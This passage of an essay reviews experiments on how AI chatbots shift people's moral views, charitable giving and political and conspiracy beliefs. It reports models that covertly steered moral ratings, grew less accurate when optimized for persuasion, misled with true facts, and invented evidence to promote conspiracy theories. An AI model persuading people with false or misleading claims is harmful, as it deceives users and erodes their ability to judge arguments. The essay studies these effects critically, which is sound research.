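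If people use advice to escape a dilemma, those who find it hard should be the most likely to take the advice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found a similar pattern. They showed 56 younger and 74 older adults ChatGPT's arguments against whatever the person had just decided about two trolley dilemmas. In one dilemma 32% reversed their decision, and in the other 37% did. People who had been less confident, or who had found the decision harder, were more likely to reverse it, while general trust in AI made no difference. But people who were nearly undecided would need little to change their minds, and a good argument could be enough, just as a wish to escape could. The study also had no group that decided twice without reading a counterargument, so some of the reversals might have happened without one.

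Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had 165 people resolve trolley-style dilemmas. One group heard recorded answers from a supposed AI, another heard similar answers with a sentence or two of ethical justification, and a third heard six actors give identical answers on a video call. A control group answered alone. The researchers wrote the answers to contradict common moral views. The AI that gave justifications swayed people far more than the AI that didn't (d = 0.80), and about as much as the actors.

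The idea of red flags could reconcile this finding with the laptop result. Plenty of people would sell a laptop to the highest bidder, so recommending it without giving a reason raises no suspicion. An unexplained answer that offends common morality does raise suspicion, and several participants who heard one decided that the AI was undertrained or "soulless". A justification may have removed that suspicion, though nobody has tested this explanation. The experiment is also weaker evidence than its effect size suggests, because each group had only about 40 people and the justified answers were longer. The measure of conformity is puzzling too, since Venerina and colleagues took their baseline from the control group, which heard no AI, yet counted closeness to that baseline as conformity.

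Ratings and belief shift can also agree. In a University of Regensburg dissertation, Wolff had people make a moral decision, read advice from an AI or a human, and decide again. The more helpful people found the advice, the more likely they were to revise their decision. Wolff compared readers with one another, while the laptop experiment compared versions of the advice, so both results can hold. People who change their minds may call the advice helpful because it persuaded them, even if adding reasons to it would not have persuaded anyone else.

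### Two weeks after the chat

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the advice. We might expect a change of opinion to last longer if people weighed and understood the reasons than if they took someone else's word. Two experiments from 2026 had people discuss moral questions with a chatbot and asked them the same questions again two weeks later.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 to 9. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. For four of the acts, the chatbot steered them away from their rating without telling them. It brought up excuses such as pressure and good motives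 if they had rated the act above 5, and stressed harm and broken duties if they had rated it below 5. For the other four acts, it made small talk about subjects such as whether cats are better than dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For acts where it had argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, but only 26 people are included because the rest had rated none of those acts below 5. On average, ratings barely changed after the small talk.

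Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing and equally likeable, from which Teng and colleagues infer that the influence went unnoticed. The comparison is unfair because one chatbot discussed a moral question and the other discussed pets. A person can find both convincing and still notice that one of them was arguing a case. In a fair comparison, it would be striking if one chatbot shifted beliefs more than the other but was rated no more convincing.

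The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing again, an effect known as regression to the mean. The researchers' overall index counts every move towards the middle as persuasion in the moral chats, but in the small-talk chats upward and downward drift cancel out. To check for this, they split the small-talk acts into those rated above and below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over five minutes, which supports a real immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, however, the high ratings fell even though nobody had argued about those acts, so some of the lasting change was probably drift. The abstract's claim that the effect grew stronger has little support, since the ratings after the chat and at the follow-up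 did not differ significantly.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One reasoned as a utilitarian. The other reasoned as a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even if they have the best consequences. In half of the dilemmas a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it wouldn't, so both theories condemn it. If a person rejects the harm in a share c of the cases where it doesn't pay and a share i of those where it does, the researchers' method gives two scores:

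U = c − i
D = i / (1 − U)

U measures how far a person responds to consequences, and D measures how far they reject harm regardless of consequences. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful actions whose benefits don't outweigh the harm, and six of the ten whose benefits do, has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. If they reject only four of the second ten after a chat with the utilitarian model, U rises to 0.5 and D falls slightly, to 0.8.

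The analysis of the first of their two experiments covered 124 people, who answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. The deontological model raised D without changing U, and the utilitarian model raised U without changing D. Both increases remained at the end, although the one in D had shrunk. By then, the groups differed by about half a standard deviation on D and three quarters on U. Everyone talked to one of the models, so there was no control group, but repeating the test can't by itself explain the results, because the two models changed people's answers in different ways.

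Lyu and colleagues take the lasting change as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas at the end as they had discussed with the model, so someone who had deferred to it could have just remembered the answer. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because people who had taken in the reasons should be able to apply them to other cases. The result is also less certain because 34 people, about a fifth of those recruited, dropped out.

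Their second experiment randomly assigned 274 Americans to talk to one of the two models or to no model, then asked for their views on 11 policies that neither model was programmed to discuss, such as legalizing euthanasia and making vaccination compulsory. People who had talked to the deontological model had higher D scores than people who had talked to no model, and higher D scores went with less support for the policies. The researchers estimated that the deontological model, by raising D scores, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The utilitarian model raised U scores, but this increase had no significant effect on policy views.

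These estimates depend on a statistical model of how the chats affected policy views. The researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but couldn't randomly assign their D scores, and people who reject harm in dilemmas may oppose new policies for other reasons, such as a general distrust of change. Lyu and colleagues expected deontological thinking to make people wary of any new policy, and the results fit that expectation. On their account, people who had discussed trolley-style cases became less willing to support gun restrictions and abortion rights, though nothing in the chats had given them a reason to oppose either.

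## Arguments judged by how much money readers then gave to charity

People give up nothing by telling a researcher that someone should sell a laptop online, so the changes of opinion in these experiments may have been shallow. Giving away money is a stronger sign that an argument has persuaded someone. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, ran a contest that scored moral arguments entirely by how much their readers gave to charity. People wrote all the entries, but a developer could use the same score to train a model.

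### The rules and the result

Schwitzgebel, Christopher McVey and Joshua May had tried several times to write philosophical arguments that would make people give more to charity, and failed each time. A true story about a child whom donations had rescued from poverty raised gifts by about $1 out of a possible $10. Their arguments may just have been unconvincing, so in October 2019 Schwitzgebel and Cushman published *Philosophy Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for an argument that increased giving, half for the author and half for a charity the author chose.

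An entry could be up to 500 words and had to conclude that giving to charity is good or required. To keep out storytelling, the rules banned pictures, individual people (even imaginary ones), specific events and vivid descriptions of suffering. They also banned deception, but an argument only had to be "broadly plausible", not formally valid.

Online workers each read one argument, learned that a tenth of them would receive a $10 bonus, and chose how much of it they would give to one of six charities if they got it. A control group instead read a passage about energy from a middle-school science textbook. Under the published plan, the control group would also read that some philosophers consider giving good or a duty, so the contest would measure what an argument added to that claim.

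About 100 entries arrived, roughly half of them from philosophers, psychologists and experimental economists. The organisers picked 20 that were well written, likely to convince and different from one another, and tested them on about 2,500 people in April 2020. Average gifts ranged from $2.22 to $3.54, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The best five went into a second round, with about 335 readers each. Schwitzgebel reports that the control group gave $2.58 on average, while the finalists' readers averaged between $3.32 and $3.98. Readers of every finalist gave clearly more than the control group, with no reliable differences among the finalists.

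Participants also answered questions about how convincing the text was and whether it had changed their attitude or their gift. On a combined scale from −21 to 21, the winning argument scored 8.4, the other four finalists between 3.2 and 6.3, and the science passage about energy 4.7. Those four finalists raised gifts by 29% to 50%, although their readers' answers didn't differ significantly from those of people who read the science passage. A developer who rewarded high ratings would therefore have trained an AI system to copy only the winner, even though all five arguments raised donations.

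### The price of preventing blindness

The winning argument was by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for arguing that affluent people should give far more to the poor. It was about trachoma, an eye infection that can slowly blind children. They wrote that a $25 gift can prevent someone from going blind, and that most of us would pay $25,000 or more to save our own child's sight. They argued that the suffering of children in poor countries must matter more than a thousandth as much as our own child's, so it is good to support agencies that prevent blindness from trachoma.

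The moral premise is modest and most people would accept it, but the price is doubtful. When the organisers asked for a source, Singer and Lindauer cited a 2006 estimate of $7.14 for a treatment with a 77% cure rate. They had raised the cost estimate to $25 to be cautious. The treatment is surgery on eyelids that have turned inwards, and not everyone who needs it would otherwise go blind. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2009) estimated that preventing one case of full blindness takes 6 to 20 successful operations. On some assumptions, preventing one case cost well over $1,000.

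Singer knew about the problem. A 2017 forum post, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, had criticized a similar figure in one of his talks, and he replied that he was "suitably chastened" for not checking it more thoroughly. In the same discussion, an infectious disease doctor defended a figure of about $100.

The argument still works if preventing blindness costs $1,000, because a distant child's suffering then need only matter more than a twenty-fifth as much as our own child's, which most people would still grant. But as Singer and Lindauer wrote it, the argument probably has a false premise, the $25 price. Participants couldn't check the price during the experiment, so it would have raised as much money whether or not it was true.

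Two other finalists show how little the score depended on the kind of reasoning. Julius Hege's entry ($3.32) relied mostly on the wide agreement among ethicists, religions and the public that charity is good. In his entry ($3.84), Adriano Mannino argued that keeping $10 that could protect four children from malaria is much like accepting $10 to expose them to it. Many philosophers reject that comparison because they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

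### Which features went with larger gifts

Schwitzgebel, Cushman, Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow later tested 90 of the submitted arguments on about 9,000 people. They coded each argument for twenty features and compared the average gift for arguments with and without each feature. Schwitzgebel published the differences in *What Types of Argument Convince People* (February 2024). The differences appear below, beside a judgment of whether each feature could make an argument sounder by supplying a true premise or closing a gap in the inference.

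| Feature | Arguments | Difference in gift | Could it make the argument sounder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 4 | +$0.60 | Yes, as a moral premise |
| Human evolution | 5 | +$0.55 | Indirectly, by explaining away indifference to strangers |
| Children | 27 | +$0.49 | Rarely, since adults' suffering matters too |
| What about $10 can achieve | 17 | +$0.41 | Yes, if the figure is true |
| How little a rich donor loses | 27 | +$0.40 | Yes, if the reader is rich |
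| How much a poor recipient gains | 36 | +$0.40 | Yes, if true |
| Someone close to the reader | 3 | +$0.34 | Indirectly, as a test of consistency |
| Particular hardships | 49 | +$0.30 | Yes, if donations relieve them |
| The reader's good fortune | 35 | +$0.27 | Yes, if the reader is fortunate |
| A single issue | 8 | +$0.21 | No |
| Something is better than nothing | 6 | +$0.15 | Yes, by answering an objection |
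| Experts' views | 27 | +$0.07 | Indirectly, as evidence for a premise |
| Outside sources | 18 | +$0.07 | Indirectly, as evidence for a premise |
| How common giving is | 7 | +$0.05 | No |
| Luck | 14 | +$0.02 | Yes, as a moral premise |
| Religion | 9 | −$0.07 | Only if the religious premise is true |
| Taking another's perspective | 8 | −$0.14 | Indirectly, as support for a moral premise |
| Inspiring others to give | 9 | −$0.14 | Yes, if true |
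| Replies to counterarguments | 19 | −$0.15 | Yes, by closing gaps |
| The reader's self-interest | 22 | −$0.30 | No, if the conclusion is about duty |

Schwitzgebel calls these figures tentative, and a few don't match the averages printed beside them. For perspective-taking, the reported figure is a loss of 14 cents, but the averages imply a gain of six.

Several features near the top of the table are relevant to whether someone should give. For example, people have a reason to donate if a small sum does a lot of good and they would barely miss it. But replying to counterarguments, which does as much as any feature in the table to repair a faulty inference, was associated with smaller donations. Ana's friend could have considered what else might cancel a promise, which would have fixed the argument that her promise binds because nobody threatened her. Adding such a passage in the charity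 experiment wouldn't have raised donations and might have lowered them. The evidence that it lowers them is weak, because about one of the twenty tests would be expected to produce a p-value as low as 0.048 by chance.

The features also came in bundles, because the researchers tested whatever people had submitted. Schwitzgebel gave each argument a point for each of the ten features with the largest effects and fitted a line:

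predicted gift = $3.09 + $0.13 × number of features

The best of the 90 arguments had eight of the ten features and raised $4.88 on average, compared with $3.40 for the rest. As a commenter on the post pointed out, one very successful argument can make all its features look effective, even those that did nothing. Luck probably raised its average a little too, since only about 100 people read each argument. But if all 90 had been equally good, the highest average would have been only about $4.15.

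Alex Garinther adapted that argument from a text by Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. It opens in capital letters with a promise that reading on will change you. The claims that follow are that distant children matter as much as nearby ones, that evolution explains why we care less about them, and that a $5 mosquito net can save a life. That last claim is possible, but another entrant quoted GiveWell's 2019 estimate of $2,331 for each death averted by the Against Malaria Foundation, which would give a $5 gift about one chance in 470 of saving someone.

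*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, the four researchers' fuller analysis of the same data, changes the ranking. The arguments that worked best mentioned children, the specific impact of a donation, or large benefits at low cost. Mentions of equality, mentions of the reader's good fortune, and replies to counterarguments were among the weaker predictors of giving. Impact and cost are relevant to a donor, but a writer who wants to raise more money has an incentive to exaggerate the impact and understate the cost.

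Arguments may not be the best way to raise money. In *Engaging Charitable Giving*, Schwitzgebel, McVey and May (2022) compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child helped by donations. Schwitzgebel reported the results in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022). Lindauer and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between their argument and an emotional appeal with a picture. A developer who rewards only donations might end up with a model that tells moving stories and gives no reasons.

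### Guilt, and a contest in reverse

One entrant, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the contest results, suggested that all five finalists worked by making readers feel guilty. A reader of the trachoma argument, for example, might give to avoid feeling like someone who values a poor child's sight at less than a thousandth of their own child's. The entrant's own argument, which he now thought mediocre, had listed cost estimates without making anyone feel bad about keeping the money.

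An argument that makes people feel guilty can still be sound, since guilt is appropriate if keeping the $10 really is wrong. But a false premise can make people feel guilty too. The guilt explanation also fits some finalists better than others. Erik Nook assured readers in his entry that they should feel good about whatever they chose, and the entry still raised $3.86. Another commenter suspected that people gave partly to please the researchers or to look generous, and doubted that the effect would last.

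An anonymous commenter worried that the same method could find the most persuasive case for almost anything. They proposed a second contest, with the same measurements, for the best argument against donating, and wanted to publish the two winners together. Someone else offered to help pay for it.

This second contest would also reveal something that the first one can't. Suppose polish, guilt and the wish to please add an amount s to the effect of any skilful argument, whichever side it takes, and that being on the right side adds a further amount t. If giving is right, arguments for giving raise gifts by F and arguments against lower them by A, where

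F = s + t
A = s − t

so t = (F − A) / 2. The five finalists raised gifts by about $1.12 on average. That could be all skill, all reasons or any mixture, because the contest measured only F. If equally polished arguments against giving lowered gifts by $1.12 as well, t would be zero. If they lowered gifts by only 20 cents, t would be 46 cents.

Two arguments with contradictory conclusions can't both be sound. If both moved readers equally, we would know that the size of the effect doesn't indicate which one, if either, is sound, even if we didn't know which side was right.

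Unequal effects would be harder to interpret. Someone who was going to give nothing can't give less, which limits A. But a reader who wants to keep the money may welcome a reason to do so, which increases A. The right answer may also differ between readers. In the first round, 26% of participants reported moderate or significant hardship because of the pandemic, and some of them may have been right to keep the $10. The test would work better with many arguments on each side of questions whose answers are less disputed.

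Landes and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they gave people advice on both sides of everyday dilemmas. Most participants already favoured the altruistic option, so selfish advice could change more people's minds than altruistic advice could.

### Donation appeals by GPT-4.5

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared charity appeals written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with appeals written by people. In each of two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, participants saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer research charity, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. They didn't know who had written the posts. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science. In the second, they were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 prizes given for the posts that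 raised the most.

| | First: GPT-4.5 | First: people | Second: GPT-4.5 | Second: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Persuasiveness rating (1 to 7) | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

GPT-4.5 raised more money than people did in both experiments, by 12% in the first and 27% in the second, though the second gap was less than a third of a cent per post. None of these people were professional fundraisers, but another experiment in 2026 compared AI with professional canvassers. Posts tailored to a reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised more than generic posts only in the second experiment.

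Caffier and colleagues didn't test arguments against giving, but they held the merits of the cause constant in another way. They rotated the charities, so some participants saw a charity with a GPT-4.5 post and others saw the same charity with a human one. A charity doesn't deserve more money because a model wrote its post. GPT-4.5's lead might come partly from giving better information about the charities, but a post could have only 280 characters, which left little room for reasons.

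Appeal is the more likely explanation. Length doesn't explain GPT-4.5's advantage, since the students' posts were slightly longer. GPT-4.5 used longer words, a more varied vocabulary, more positive emotion and more moral language than either group of people. The researchers didn't vary these features separately, so they can't tell which of them increased donations. They told everyone, including GPT-4.5, to avoid false claims, but they don't report checking the posts for accuracy.

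## Political persuasion studies in which more convincing models were less accurate

Researchers who study political persuasion have gone further than Caffier and colleagues by checking the accuracy of hundreds of thousands of claims by AI models. In their experiments, a model discusses a policy with a participant, and the researchers measure how much the participant's beliefs change. Policy arguments rest partly on facts, so a fact-checker can test some of their premises.

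### Three ways to make a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in Britain that produced 76,977 sets of answers. They tested 19 language models, from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The chats covered 707 political positions on subjects such as immigration, healthcare and climate change, balanced between left and right. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

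Commercial models differ in size and training, so comparing them doesn't show why one is more persuasive than another. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open-source models with up to 405 billion parameters and gave them all the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.8 points of persuasion among these models, but size had no reliable effect among commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the newer version's post-training, which is the stage after a model has learned to predict text and includes RLHF.

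To isolate the effect of prompting, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions for the model. Some came from theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or linking the position to the listener's core moral values, and one was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

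The third method was post-training for persuasion, which took two forms. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model that predicted, from the conversation so far, how far the person's opinion would move, instead of predicting ratings. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

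Picking replies in this way doesn't change the persuading model, as reinforcement learning would. If the scores and the true effects of the replies are roughly bell-shaped, the expected gain from each choice is

gain = m × ρ × σ

where σ is how much the candidates vary in real persuasiveness, ρ is the correlation between their scores and their real persuasiveness, and m is about 1.63 for the best of 12 replies and 1.87 for the best of 20. A model that writes much the same reply every time has a small σ, so it gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their reward model added 2.3 points to the open-source models but only about 0.6 to the commercial ones. It raised a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older and much larger GPT-4o. Supervised fine-tuning made no significant difference to persuasion.

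### How accurate the claims were

GPT-4o picked out every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all. A version with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. To test the procedure, they gave 198 messages to two professional fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' average scores correlated with the software's at 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims.

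That high correlation shows good agreement about which messages were more accurate, but the software could still have been consistently too lenient or too strict. All 198 messages also came from the older GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show whether the software was as good at judging messages from other models.

Overall, the software rated 81% of claims as accurate. The table shows how many percentage points persuasion and accuracy rose or fell when the researchers changed one thing.

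| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 (all models, against the plain instruction) | −16 (newer GPT-4o, against the other instructions) |
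| Instruction to fabricate information, instead of the facts instruction (one open-source model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to use high-quality facts lowered the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%. It also made GPT-4.5 less accurate in both experiments that used it. Across the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, the average conversation contained 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with about six claims and 16% across all conditions. The most persuasive conversations therefore contained roughly 15 accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, compared with about five and one in a typical conversation.

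More persuasive models weren't always less accurate. Among the open-source models with identical further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Models became more persuasive but less accurate when researchers optimized them for persuasion or told them to use more facts. The newer GPT-4o, whose post-training OpenAI has kept private, was also more persuasive but less accurate.

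### Whether the falsehoods did the persuading

The researchers assigned models, instructions and post-training at random, so we can be fairly confident that these choices caused the changes in persuasion and accuracy. But this doesn't show that the inaccurate claims persuaded people. A model that has to produce 25 facts instead of ten may run out of facts it has learned well and start inventing others, so the extra falsehoods could be a by-product of making more claims.

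Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence for this explanation. Telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak, though, because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, which might be too little to measurably change opinions.

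The importance of the number of claims is also partly inferred. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change a reply's length, tone and structure. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. A better test would vary how much a model writes while keeping its instructions the same.

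### Debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran something close to that test while comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text without being told whether they were talking to a person or a model. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use facts and evidence.

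The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. After the first study, 43 of them returned for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Both columns below are in points on the 100-point opinion scale.

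| Persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). The limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is strong evidence that the lead came from volume, although a word limit also cuts explanations and examples. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the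 variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

The limit also lowered participants' ratings of their partner. Ratings of argument strength and of how much participants felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as ratings of enjoyment or feeling understood. Ratings of argument strength therefore partly reflected how much the model wrote.

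Participants were also bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it score false claims lower than true ones.

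In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The model was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, as the most successful entries in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's contest did. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by seven pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they might do better in person.

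Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

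### Whether truth has an advantage

Policies aren't true or false in the way that a claim about the moon landing is, so these experiments can't show whether it is easier to argue for the truth. Conspiracy theories are better suited to testing this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. They kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Automated fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

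In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. In the second, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant in either experiment. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chat.

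Let s again be the effect of skill and t the effect of being on the right side. Debunking a theory then has an effect of s + t, and promoting one has an effect of s − t. Almost all the persuasion came from skill. The researchers estimated t at about −0.8 points in the first experiment and +0.5 in the second, and both 95% intervals include zero. A second charity contest, for arguments against giving, would allow the same kind of comparison.

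Debunking did better in other ways. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After the chats that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants they had probably heard false claims, a second chatbot rebutted those claims one by one, and belief fell below its starting level. In a later experiment, people wrote a social media post before and after the chat and said whether they would share it. Debunking changed these posts far more than promotion did, although the posts were hypothetical.

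In the first two experiments, however, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory higher than the debunker for argument strength and new information. In the first, the promoter's arguments scored 4.1 out of 5 and the debunker's scored 3.8. People had named theories they half believed, so the promoter was partly agreeing with them, much as the flattering chatbots did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The evidence across all four experiments is less clear, because the article's abstract conflicts with its pooled analysis, in which the debunker scored higher.

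### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the conspiracy theories, 6% of its claims were false, down from 23% in the second experiment. Arguing for the theories raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking them still lowered it by 11 points (t ≈ 3.2).

Part of this gain came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory but didn't. This happened in 15% of the conversations with that instruction, and the model often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did follow its instructions, the effect of promotion was 64% as large as in the second experiment and barely distinguishable from zero (t was about 1.5).

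A model can mislead without saying anything false. It can pick suggestive facts, leave out context and combine true claims to imply a false conclusion, which researchers call paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the chatbot promoting the belief raised it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each claim separately can't catch paltering, because each claim may be true.

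The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and lowered belief by 14 points. Only 4% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. A developer can evidently build a model that resists promoting falsehoods, though Costello and colleagues can't tell which part of OpenAI's training produced this behaviour.

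### When the premises are moral

This kind of fact-checking could test premises in many moral arguments. Software with web search might well have flagged Singer and Lindauer's claim that $25 can prevent someone from going blind. But Costello and colleagues' software scored only concrete factual claims and set aside value judgments about politics. It would not have scored the premise that everyone ought to keep every promise, no matter what, so a moral argument could rest on that premise and still get a perfect accuracy score.

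Paltering, or misleading with true statements, is also familiar in moral arguments. For example, the argument that Ana must drive Ben home because nobody threatened her has only true premises but misleads by what it leaves out. An instruction to be accurate wouldn't change the argument.

That instruction worked in the conspiracy experiments because GPT-4o could distinguish many true claims from false ones and the researchers could check its answers against the web. A model told to use only true moral premises would have to rely on its own moral judgments, and no outside source would settle whether they were right. Corrections would also be harder. The second chatbot could list the first one's false claims, but someone who has accepted a doubtful moral premise needs an argument against it, and may doubt that argument too.

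It is less clear whether the volume of facts would matter as much in moral arguments. In the laptop experiment, good reasons added little to a bare recommendation, perhaps because the dilemma left readers little to learn. A voter, by contrast, may never have heard most of the facts about a housing policy. The weak result for appeals to moral values also suggests that volume may matter less. But a chatbot arguing about euthanasia could still overwhelm a reader with facts about other countries' laws, and the reader might mistake their number for strong support for the moral premise.

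### McKenna on which worries are overblown

McKenna sets aside lying and deliberate misuse to ask what would be wrong with persuasive AI that offered genuine reasons for conclusions its owners believed. He thinks the fear of "hyper-persuasion" raised by the philosopher Luciano Floridi is overblown. He argues that political persuasion usually has small effects because people watch for signs that someone is untrustworthy, and that better technology may never overcome this wariness. He also finds it a little alarmist to suppose that people will stop working through arguments for themselves and lose the ability to understand both sides.

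He takes concerns about quantity and control more seriously. People rely on one another for arguments, and he says this "marketplace of arguments" should ideally represent the main reasons on every side. AI can flood it in minutes, and he thinks only a few companies have the resources to build the models. Those companies could therefore decide which arguments people encounter, even if they meant well. He calls this "sophistry on steroids".

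Later evidence counts against parts of this assessment. McKenna relied on studies in which AI was about as persuasive as people, but in 2026 AI beat champion debaters, and participants didn't seem to notice inaccurate claims. The AI's effect on opinions had largely faded after ten months, though, which fits McKenna's view that lasting persuasion is difficult. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) predicts that AI will far exceed human persuaders within our lifetimes and may not be reliably truthful.

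His emphasis on quantity is better supported, since the models' lead over debaters depended on how much the models could write. The claim that only a few companies could dominate is weaker. A small open-source model, with a reward model picking its replies, was as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before, so many other groups could enter the marketplace. That would increase the number of arguments but might leave a handful of companies with less control over them.

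McKenna also doubts that rules could settle the matter. Even if everyone agreed that persuasive AI should use only valid arguments with true premises, people would still disagree about which premises are true, and therefore about which systems were following the rule. His example is a chatbot that promotes a new vaccine, because people who distrust the vaccine would see the chatbot as propaganda. Developers can point these critics to trial data, but they have nothing comparable to offer someone who rejects a chatbot's premise about what we owe to strangers.

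## The dispute over whether human feedback taught models to mislead

When Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among a dozen candidate replies, their open-source chatbots became more persuasive and slightly less accurate. That reward model predicted changes of opinion, but choosing arguments by their ratings can similarly favour appeal over soundness. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF has this effect in practice, because the best-known experiment on the question had serious faults.

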